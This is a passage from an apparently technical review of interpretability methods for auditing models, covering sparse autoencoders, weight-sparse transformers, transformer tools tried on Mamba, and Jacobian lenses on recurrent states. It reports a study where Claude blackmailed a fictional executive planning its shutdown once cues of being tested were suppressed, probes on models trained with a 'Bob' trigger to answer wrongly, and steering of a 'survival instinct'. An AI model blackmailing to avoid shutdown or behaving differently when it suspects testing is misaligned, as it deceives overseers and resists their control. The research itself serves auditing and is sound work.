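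The number of values in a model is therefore a poor guide to how hard the model is to audit. A dictionary is much longer than the vector it describes, and some dictionaries have millions of items. A dictionary can still be easier to read than the vector because only a few items are active at a time and each ideally has a single meaning.

A larger dictionary isn't necessarily better. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that larger sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, had lower losses, but cautions that the loss is only a proxy for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. In a test on Google's Gemma models, *FADE* (2025) found that increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 items did not in itself make written descriptions fit the items better, probably because a larger dictionary splits concepts more finely, which makes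 each one harder to describe.

It is also hard to tell whether a dictionary has found the features the model uses, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Chanin audited six such tests. Two, which measure what happens when researchers switch off selected items, were so unreliable that he advises against using them. At some settings, scores on these two tests fell as the autoencoder trained. The best of the six could distinguish very different autoencoders but was poor at separating similar ones.

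Some concepts also don't fit into a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges days, ages, temperatures and colours along curves or curved surfaces. When they gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so the shape affects its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders broke these shapes into many overlapping pieces. An auditor who looked at one piece could easily mislabel it, and changing one piece can push the activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why interventions on single items often have weak or erratic effects.

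Finally, a dictionary describes what is in a vector but doesn't explain how the model's layers produced it. Superposition makes that harder to explain too, because it affects the weights that connect features as well as the features themselves. In their informal research note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting "interference weights" a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining it in general.

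### Few connections instead of few parameters

OpenAI researchers tried to prevent features from becoming tangled, rather than separate them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. A zero weight acts as a missing connection, so each neuron could exchange information with only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only about one in four internal values to be active at once.

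The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do it. They held every component outside the circuit at its average value so that it carried no information about the input. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense transformers that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

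The circuit for closing a string has 12 components and nine connections. An early layer computes two signals from the opening quotation mark. The first signal marks that a quotation mark is present, and the second gives its type, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and copies the second as a value. The model then outputs the matching mark.

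A circuit for counting brackets provided stronger evidence than the untested labels on the driving controller's neurons, because it let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. When a Python list contains another list, the model has to close two brackets instead of one. They found that the model estimated the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model omit the second closing bracket. It did, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

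Most of the circuits are probably less tidy than these. The researchers examined three by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. In the more complicated circuits, several components still shared a concept or took part in unrelated tasks.

The experiment also separates two meanings of "small", having few parameters in total and having few connections per neuron. When Gao and colleagues made the model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it had more parameters in total but fewer connections per neuron. Its circuits became simpler and its predictions improved. When they instead held the total size fixed and removed more connections, the circuits became simpler but the predictions got worse. Having few connections helped an auditor, and a larger network could have few connections with less harm to its predictions. That fits the comparison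 of robot controllers by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in which the sparsely wired design had the clearest neurons.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal capability, both to train and to run. They do not expect the approach to reach the level of the most advanced models, and they had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. The extra computation also conflicts with the low running costs that developers of compact models mainly promise.

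Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked the more demanding question of whether an auditor can explain single weights without choosing a task first. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. If the rule is correct, only the first restoration should repair the predictions.

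They tried this on the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, on a sparse model trained on simple stories, on a dense model with the same architecture as the story model, and on Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million parameters. The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Consistently, on ten more samples |
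|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Pythia-70m is tiny by current standards, yet almost none of its weights had a dependable explanation. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and the sparse one did about six times better. The dense models might do better if researchers examined groups of weights, because a single weight may not be a meaningful unit in a dense network. The first and last columns are also a warning for auditors, because about one in eight of Pythia's weights had a rule that seemed to work, but nearly all of those rules failed the stricter test.

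### Does interpretability rise or fall with size?

Some measurements suggest that small models should be easier to audit neuron by neuron. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) sampled 1,000 neurons from each of several language models of different sizes and measured how selectively they responded to particular features. The most selective responses stood out less as the models grew.

Other findings suggest that larger networks separate features better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study in which Gurnee and Tegmark looked for known features using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. On average, larger models represented the features more sparsely and specifically, splitting general concepts into more precise ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that adding neurons to each layer of toy networks made the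 neurons less polysemantic but increased the computation required. The same review describes an unresolved dispute about whether neurons with a single meaning help or hurt a model's performance.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. In a wider model, feature directions can overlap less while individual neurons become more mixed, since the model also learns more features and need not align them with its neurons. Small size may therefore make neurons easier to inspect but directions harder to find.

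A direct test of the developers' claim would compare a small and a large model of equal capability, with auditors trying to explain or predict the behaviour of both. Gao and colleagues came close when they matched sparse and dense models by how well they predicted code, but they were comparing numbers of connections rather than model size. Most studies of model size compare small models with larger, more capable ones, so they can't show whether a small model is easier to read or just has less in it.

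## Transformer interpretability tools tried on Mamba

If a fixed-size state makes a language model easier to audit, the usual interpretability tools should work at least as well on Mamba as on a transformer of similar size. The comparison somewhat favors transformers, because researchers developed and tested most of those tools on them, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. A tool that works poorly on Mamba may only need adapting.

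The first studies, in 2024, mainly tested whether the tools worked on Mamba at all. Later studies traced the influence of individual tokens more precisely and compared how different architectures solve the same problem.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Paulo and colleagues tried three transformer interpretability tools on Mamba in 2024. Their closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b-8k, a transformer trained on the same dataset.

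They began with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards a behaviour. They took pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending with the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the opposite answer. The steering vector for a layer was the difference between two averages:

v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | opposite)

Here h is the residual stream at the answer letter. They added multiples of v, usually between −3 and 3, and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed. The seven behaviours included hallucination, sycophancy and a "survival instinct". The largest change was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and several behaviours barely changed in either model. At 7 billion parameters, the recurrent model RWKV-v5 also responded less than the transformer Llama 2 on some behaviours, though more consistently.

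These results don't support Paulo and colleagues' expectation that the compressed state would make recurrent models easier to steer. The researchers also steered the state directly, by calculating the same difference between averages for the state and adding it there. Steering both the state and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. This is probably because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

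The state was more useful because a change to it can carry forward by itself, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every token while the model writes. Paulo and colleagues subtracted the state for "Write in English" from the state for "Use French" and added half of the difference to RWKV-v5's state once, just before its reply. Asked in English for a story about dogs, the model wrote one in French. They give only a few such examples and no success rate, but the result fits a later finding by Afendulev and colleagues that two hybrids kept an instruction about the answer's language in their recurrent state.

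The second tool was the lens, which translates an internal vector into words the model is inclined to produce. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream h at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final steps, a normalisation and the output matrix W_U:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

The tuned lens first replaces h with Ah + b, where A and b are learned separately for each layer to make the lens's predictions resemble the model's final ones. In both Mamba and RWKV-v4, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and improved steadily from layer to layer, as it does in transformers. At the same relative depth, it was less accurate on Mamba than on Pythia, a family of transformers. Paulo and colleagues suspect the gap comes from Mamba's use of the same matrix to encode input tokens and choose output tokens, rather than from recurrence.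 Because the matrix is shared, a lens on Mamba's earliest layers mostly shows the word the model has just read. Both lenses read the residual stream, and researchers fitted lenses to the recurrent state only later.

The last experiment came closest to a real audit. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy Alice prompts to detect the correct answer from the residual stream, then tested them on hard Bob prompts.

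Each probe's score is how often it would rank a randomly chosen true case above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. Logistic regression, a more common method, scored 0.76 and 0.69. So an auditor could often recover the right answer from either model while it was giving the wrong one. But on two arithmetic tasks, the probes scored close to 0.5 on both models.

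Paulo and colleagues also built an automatic detector that flags Bob prompts by their unusual pattern of probe outputs. Here the order was reversed, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM, depending on the type of probe. With only one pair of models, these gaps are too small to show that either architecture is easier to read or monitor.

### A circuit that finds the missing name

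Probes and lenses find information in a model without explaining how the model uses it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the mechanism that a Mamba model uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The model has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0 to 47. One prompt begins "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren went to the office" and continues "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct answer is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. The model answered about 96% of such prompts correctly.

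Their main intervention was resample ablation. They changed one name throughout the prompt so that the correct answer changed too, and ran the model on this altered version. They then copied internal values from the altered run into the original run, one layer and one token position at a time. A value mattered if copying it pushed the model towards the altered answer. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects.

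A second experiment separated layers that move information between tokens from layers that only process each token in place. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped every layer from passing along information specific to the original prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always needed layers 15 and 39 but did not need layer 0 in 82% of cases. Layer 39 was therefore a bottleneck for moving names, while layer 0 mostly had another role.

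Layer 39's short convolution moved each name forward by one token, so the layer wrote "Isaac" to the recurrent state at the comma that follows it. An auditor who examined only the write at the name's own token would have missed it. The state then carried the names forward, and layer 39 passed the relevant information to the residual stream at the last token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by swapping names inside the model. For each name, they averaged the values entering layer 39's recurrence one token after the name. To replace one name with another, they subtracted the first name's average and added the second's. The model then favoured the substituted name in more than 95% of cases.

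The explanation still doesn't cover how the model detects that Isaac and Lauren appear twice, which it must do to choose Lucas. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked poorly in the last two positions, where names appear for the second time, so something had marked the repeats. Layer 39's convolution reaches back only two tokens, which isn't far enough to detect them, so an earlier layer must be involved. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how that layer marks repeated names, or how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer.

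They also ran an automated search, which used gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers mattered. It found a set of connections that could do the task with 85% accuracy. A finer search inside the layers produced a circuit that reached 88% on new prompts. These searches identify which connections are enough for most prompts, but not what each connection does. The transformer tools worked on Mamba, but they only partly explained how a small model does one simple task.

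Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), cited by Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, located facts in Mamba and edited them with ROME (rank-one model editing), a method from earlier work on language models. A rank-one edit adds a correction, uvᵀ, to one of the model's weight matrices. The vector v picks out an internal pattern, such as the one for a particular city, and u sets how the output changes when that pattern appears. An auditor can use such edits to test a claim about where a fact can be controlled. But they change the model's parameters rather than its recurrent state, so they provide little evidence about whether that state is easy to inspect.

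### Tracing an output back to earlier tokens

A transformer computes attention weights as it runs, so an auditor can immediately see how much each earlier token contributed to an attention layer's output. Mamba computes no such weights, but an auditor can recover them by unrolling the update, as Ali and colleagues did. Applying the update three times to a state that starts at zero gives:

s_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3

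The layer's third output is y_3 = C_3 s_3, and the first input contributes to it with a weight of C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1. The weights for all pairs of tokens form the hidden attention matrix. In the earlier one-number example, where A is always 0.5 and B and C are always 1, the weights at the third token are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The inputs 4, 0 and 2 contribute 1, 0 and 2 to the final value of 3. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 also give 3, but all of it comes from the last token. The final state is the same in both cases, so the auditor needs the inputs and coefficients from every step to tell them apart.

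These weights differ from ordinary attention weights. In a transformer, the score between two tokens depends on a query from one and a key from the other. In Mamba, the product of A's makes the weight depend on every token in between as well, and any of them can shrink the earlier token's contribution. The weights can also be negative, and they don't have to add up to one.

The matrix is exact for one channel of one recurrence, but a readable map of the whole model requires approximations. To make such a map, Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over all channels in a layer, added a term for information that bypasses the layer, and multiplied the results across layers. They tested these maps on image classifiers by blacking out the pixels ranked most important and measuring how quickly accuracy fell.

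When Ali and colleagues blacked out the most important pixels first, Mamba's average accuracy with this method was 18.8%, compared with 20.6% for a transformer. Lower accuracy is better in this test because it means the map correctly identified pixels the model needed. When they removed the least important pixels first, higher accuracy was better, and the transformer scored 43.5% to Mamba's 41.9%. They warn against using these scores to rank the models themselves, since the scores may partly reflect how badly each model handles missing pixels.

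The hidden attention matrix also starts too late to give a token's full contribution. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and a nonlinear function called SiLU transforms the mixture. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, extended the accounting to include these steps. LaTIM, their method, splits the convolution's output into one part per token and follows each part through the recurrence, the gate and the layer's output matrix. The result is a vector T_i(x_j), the share of the layer's output at token i that comes from token j. To get a single score, the simplest version takes the vector's length:

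C_ij = ‖T_i(x_j)‖

SiLU makes this split approximate, because SiLU(a + b) generally differs from SiLU(a) + SiLU(b). For a = 1 and b = −1, the first is 0 and the second is about 0.46. LaTIM uses the approximation so that it can work on existing models. Pitorro and Treviso also removed SiLU from a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model and trained it further, which eliminated the error and gave auditors an exact breakdown. The model's translations from German were only slightly worse, scoring 83.3 on a standard quality measure, compared with 83.6 for a model that had the same extra training but kept SiLU.

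Even in the exact version, the shares add up to the layer's output only for the text the model processed. They don't show what the output would be without a given token, because removing that token would also change the gates and the coefficients A, B and C.

Pitorro and Treviso tested LaTIM on tasks where they knew which tokens should matter. They trained small models to copy a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should depend mainly on its original. They then measured how well each method's scores picked out the right pairs, where 1 is perfect. On Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.86 and hidden attention 0.49. The gain was much smaller on the original Mamba, where the same version of LaTIM scored 0.41 and hidden attention 0.36.

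The LaTIM paper compared each method's scores with human judgements of which words correspond in German-to-English translation. LaTIM's error rate was between 0.44 and 0.52 across four Mamba models, while hidden attention's was about 0.85. These figures come from the layer that gave the best result for each method. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would have no known correct answers to use in choosing that layer. MambaLRP, an older method that combines all the layers, did almost as well as LaTIM on the original Mamba, with error rates of 0.47 and 0.50.

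LaTIM can also help diagnose a mistake. In one test, Mamba-2 had to find the number paired with the key "itchy-obligation" in a long text with several keys, but gave the wrong one. LaTIM's map showed that the model had not focused consistently on the right key, while the hidden attention map often pointed to misleading tokens. Pitorro and Treviso acknowledge that such maps are harder to check on tasks like this one, where nobody knows exactly which tokens the model should use at each step.

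Attention weights are also an imperfect standard for judging Mamba. Pitorro and Treviso cite several studies, including Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, that question whether the weights faithfully reflect a transformer's decisions. A token can have a large weight but a small value vector, and so contribute little. By deeper layers, each token's vector also contains information from other tokens. A transformer still gives an auditor a more convenient starting point than Mamba does, but the raw weights were not enough, so researchers had already developed breakdowns similar to LaTIM for transformers.

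### The same task, solved in different ways

An auditor who knows how transformers do something may assume that Mamba does it the same way. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on associative recall. In this task, the model reads key-value pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then the query "C", and has to answer "3". Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures on lists of 32 pairs.

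To see where each model kept the link between a key and its value, they replaced the relevant key with a wrong one. They then restored the original internal values at a single token, just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer came back. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that four of the architectures assigned to the right answer at the largest size tested:

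| Architecture | Normal input | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer, a mechanism called induction finds the answer: the first layer attaches "C" to the "3" that follows it, and the second layer looks up that label when "C" appears again. In Mamba, restoring the value has almost no effect, because the information has already reached the query by the second layer. An auditor looking for induction in Mamba would find almost nothing at the expected token, even though the model usually answers correctly.

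Arora and colleagues then examined Mamba's first layer. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the short convolution moved information about a key to the next key in the list, and the recurrence retrieved it from there. Mamba could not learn the task without a convolution that covered at least two tokens. The convolution in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's larger model also moved names to a later token. An auditor who assumes the state is Mamba's only memory mechanism would miss this step in both cases.

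Models other than transformers can also use induction. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, does so, and Mamba can learn to. Arora and colleagues devised a second task, associative treecall, in which related symbols can be several tokens apart, as in "John had some chicken". Mamba performed best on this task and again retrieved the answer directly. But when the researchers removed its convolutions, it learned to attach the information at the value, as a transformer does, and still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%.

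An explanation of one Mamba model may therefore not apply to another with a slightly different design. The evidence comes from very small models trained on artificial tasks, and Arora and colleagues say that real models still need the same analysis. Their method worked on all the architectures, but they did not find the same mechanism in all of them.

### A claimed bottleneck in layer 20

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to use interpretability to improve a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba. For each layer, they used hidden attention to estimate how much each token mattered, then combined the layer's states into a weighted sum. They call the components of the result "activation subspaces".

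Layer 20 stood out in a separate analysis of the parameters. Its entropy, a measure of how widely activity spreads over the parameters' components, was 1.19, compared with 1.04 in the first 19 layers. Removing layer 20 also changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbouring layer. Mohan and colleagues concluded that layer 20 forces varied information through a narrow set of parameters.

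They then identified the 668 subspaces, out of 768, that varied most as the input changed, and switched them off one at a time. Next-token accuracy fell by at least 2% for 435 of them, so they multiplied those by five. They doubled another 155 that had little effect when switched off. They report that this adjustment, tuned once for each model on general text, raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. On one retrieval test, the 130-million-parameter Mamba improved from 84% to 92%.

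If these gains hold up, an auditor could change a recurrent model's behaviour at one layer without retraining it. But the evidence for a narrow bottleneck is weak, because the procedure selected 87% of the subspaces as sensitive and amplified most of them. The results also conflict. Mohan and colleagues report their largest gain, 17.5%, on an instruction-following test, but in their comparison of layers, the score on that test is 72.5% both with and without steering at layer 20.

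The tests of long memory used inputs of only 100 to 1,000 tokens. In one, with inputs cut to 256 tokens, the original Mamba scored 100% at all three model sizes, with or without steering, so that test couldn't measure whether steering improved its memory. Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on most tests. They made seven changes without testing each separately, so the improvement doesn't confirm that layer 20 was the problem.

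Mohan and colleagues also claim that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. When they disturbed the sensitive subspaces, Mamba became worse at completing all nine types of factual statement tested, while a transformer became worse at only two. Their headline figure, a 394% rise in perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text), matches the result for only one of the nine types, the original network of a television programme. For continents, the rise was 46%. The count of 668 suggests that the disturbance covered most of the layer. If so, the damage doesn't show that the facts were stored in a few places.

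### How close the two architectures are

Auditors can read what a model represents about as well in Mamba as in a transformer, mostly because lenses, probes and ordinary steering use the residual stream, which both architectures have. These tools' success on Mamba is useful to auditors, but it does not support the claim that a compressed recurrent state makes models easier to audit, since the tools can work without examining that state.

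Interventions also transfer well to Mamba. Copying values between runs worked in both Mamba studies that tried it, and an auditor can intervene on the recurrent state as well. Methods for explaining an output need more adaptation. An auditor of Mamba has to derive the token weights that a transformer computes anyway, account for the convolutions, and check for a different mechanism. There is still little evidence about monitoring, and the one direct comparison slightly favoured the transformer.

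None of these tools reconstructs an earlier part of a run from a copy of the state. Hidden attention and LaTIM both need a record of every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other questions that did not arise in earlier work on transformers, including how a recurrent state stores and updates information, whether features overlap in it, and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Answering them requires tools that read the state directly.

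## Reading concepts from a snapshot of Mamba's recurrent state

The most appealing part of the developers' claim is that an auditor could copy a model's compact memory at one moment and read it. Wang and Reid, of Fin AI Research, tested this in a September 2026 preprint. They translated the recurrent states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 models into words and checked whether those words included concepts that the prompt only implied.

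Their method extends the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title borrows from a neuroscience theory that selected information enters a shared "workspace" where many parts of the brain can use it.

### How the lens turns numbers into words

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number when one input number rises slightly. For the lens, the inputs are the entries of the residual stream h at layer ℓ and token t. The outputs are the entries of the residual stream at the end of the network, from which the model chooses its next token. Gurnee and colleagues computed these slopes on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them:

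J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all tokens t, all tokens t′ from t onwards, and all the passages. To read a particular vector, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own final steps, as in the logit lens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the vector pushes the model toward producing it, immediately or later in the text. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

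Suppose that h is a single number and that its slope is 1, 2 and 3 in three passages. The average is 2, so the lens converts a value of 1.5 to 3 in the final coordinates. If the slopes are 3, −3 and 0, the average is zero and the lens gives a blank reading, although h matters in two of the three passages. Gurnee and colleagues average the slopes to separate a general readiness to mention a concept from its use in one context. As a result, a blank reading doesn't prove to an auditor that a concept is absent.

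This is a practical problem. On 200 new passages, Wang and Reid compared the slopes of Mamba-2's residual stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between passages was 0.03 at the first layer, 0.16 halfway through and 0.54 near the end.

Their earlier study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), shows that a lens can miss meaningful content. They studied Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs its 48 layers four times before each prediction. A lens fitted to the end of the fourth pass showed only punctuation during the first three. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens to the end of each pass, they found meaningful words from the second pass onwards.

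### What the lens found in transformers

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the residual stream, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated concept changed the answer to match in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

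The lens has also helped researchers audit behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions for such words. This is evidence that the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour.

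A readable concept doesn't always have such an effect. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, Claude could still talk normally, recall simple facts and use correct grammar when researchers blocked this kind of representation.

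### Fitting the lens to a recurrent state

A number in the recurrent state can affect the output in two ways. The layer reads it at the current token, and it also carries over into the next state, where the layer can read it again. Wang and Reid add up both effects by working backwards from the end of the text:

g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

Here g_t is the total effect of the state at token t, r_t is its effect through the current readout alone, and A is the factor that sets how much of the old state survives. In the earlier one-number example, A is 0.5. Suppose each readout affects the final result with a slope of 1. If two more tokens follow, raising the state by 1 raises the final result by 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, while the version that counts only the current readout gives 1. Wang and Reid fitted both versions and used the full one for their main results on Mamba-2.

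They averaged g_t over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, each cut to 128 tokens, which gave one map for every block except the last. To read a snapshot, they multiplied each block's state by its map and decoded the result as before. They fitted the lens without specifying which concepts to look for, so it could not have learned the answers to the tests. Once the maps are fitted, an auditor needs only the snapshot, the maps and the model's output layer.

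Because the maps for the state and the residual stream both lead to the same final coordinates, Wang and Reid could also combine the two readings. They scaled each translated vector to length 1, so that neither could drown out the other, and added them:

r_joint = r_h / ‖r_h‖ + r_s / ‖r_s‖

### How often the lens recovers a known concept

Wang and Reid used 551 prompts from all six families written by Gurnee and colleagues. In each prompt, the model should compute a known concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next word. In the multihop family, the concept is the unstated link between two facts. In the order-of-operations family, it is an intermediate result in a calculation, such as 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The other families involve translation, planned rhymes, associations and the correct spelling of a mistyped word.

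The score depends on how high the known concept ranks in the lens's list of words, using its best rank in any block. It is the area under a curve that plots how many concepts appear in the top k against k, from 1 to 100 on a logarithmic scale. A concept ranked first scores 1, one ranked tenth scores 0.5, and one ranked hundredth or lower scores 0. A score of 0.557 therefore reflects how high the concepts ranked, not the percentage of questions the model answered correctly or of concepts the lens found.

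The table gives the scores for Mamba-2 and, for comparison, Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size:

| Task | Mamba-2, residual stream | Mamba-2, state | Mamba-2, joint | Mamba-2, shuffled state | Pythia, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.470 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.324 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.736 |
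| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.377 |

In the shuffled control, Wang and Reid rearranged the entries of the state before applying the lens. The number of entries stayed the same, but they no longer matched the lens's map. Scores collapsed on most tasks, so the state's advantage doesn't come merely from its size. The evidence is weakest for poetry, where the real state scored only 0.052 higher than the shuffled one.

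The state lens did better than the residual lens in all six families, and it still did when Wang and Reid restricted both to the middle half of the network. The large gap in order of operations is partly due to the Jacobian lens doing poorly on the residual stream. The simpler logit lens scored 0.647 there, and the tuned lens scored 0.666. The state lens's score of 0.795 is still higher, but by much less than the gap in the table.

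The other Mamba models gave similar but less uniform results. The state did better than the residual stream in five families on Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and in four on another version of Mamba-3. These counts use whichever version of the state lens did better in each family, which slightly favours the state. Adding the state and residual stream readings without rescaling them did better than the residual stream alone in at least five families on every Mamba model.

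The Pythia column doesn't show that recurrent models are easier to read than transformers. Wang and Reid did not read Pythia's key-value cache, which might contain many of the missing concepts. The models also differ in training and ability. The comparison within Mamba-2 is more reliable because both readings come from the same model processing the same prompt.

The scores also understate the difficulty of the auditor's job. Wang and Reid knew the right concept in advance and could search 63 blocks for its best rank. An auditor who took the top five words from every block would have up to 315 to consider and wouldn't know which ones mattered. The tests also include only concepts with single-token names. Gurnee and colleagues note that "prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words, and that a list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate.

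In Wang and Reid's experiment, the directions with the strongest shared effects on the output were a poor guide to the concepts, which suggests that an auditor could not save time by inspecting only those directions. At each block, they selected 16 directions in the final coordinates to which both lenses were sensitive. In Mamba-2's middle blocks, these accounted for 55% of the residual lens's total sensitivity and 66% of the state lens's. But keeping only these directions cut the joint multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while discarding them lowered it only to 0.643.

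### Seattle and May

Wang and Reid took a snapshot at every token to follow individual concepts through a prompt. In the earlier sentence about the Space Needle, both lenses detected "Seattle" at the end of "Needle". In block 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens then ranked "Seattle" first at every remaining token.

The residual stream was less consistent. While the model processed "its northern border", "Seattle" was outside the top 100 in every block. It ranked first again at the final token, in a later block. An auditor who sampled only the residual stream mid-question would have missed a concept that was easy to read from the state.

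A question asking for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald gave the opposite result. "May" became prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 still correctly answered 5. An auditor who read only the state through this lens would have missed the concept, though the state may still have contained it in a form the lens failed to translate.

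Wang and Reid chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how often concepts persist in one place and disappear from the other. In the Seattle example, the model has to identify the state, Washington, to answer "Canada". It could get there through Seattle, or it could link the Space Needle to Washington directly while Seattle remained a strong association. Seattle's steady first place in block 28 is consistent with both explanations.

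A single final snapshot would also not show when Seattle entered the state. Wang and Reid could see that it appeared at "Needle" only because they had snapshots from earlier tokens. An auditor with only the final snapshot might not be able to tell whether a user had named the city or the model had inferred it.

### Words from a long list

To measure persistence without choosing individual stories, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. One list has 20 countries, then 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words read so far appeared in the state lens's top five in at least one block, then averaged the counts over the last quarter of the list. The average was 6.7 words for Mamba-2 and 7.5 for Mamba-1.

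They also decomposed each translated state by searching for the combination of up to 25 word directions, all with positive weights, that reproduced it most closely. This found 18.6 of the list words in Mamba-2 and 18.7 in Mamba-1. Decomposition finds more words partly because a word can contribute to a state without ranking among its five strongest.

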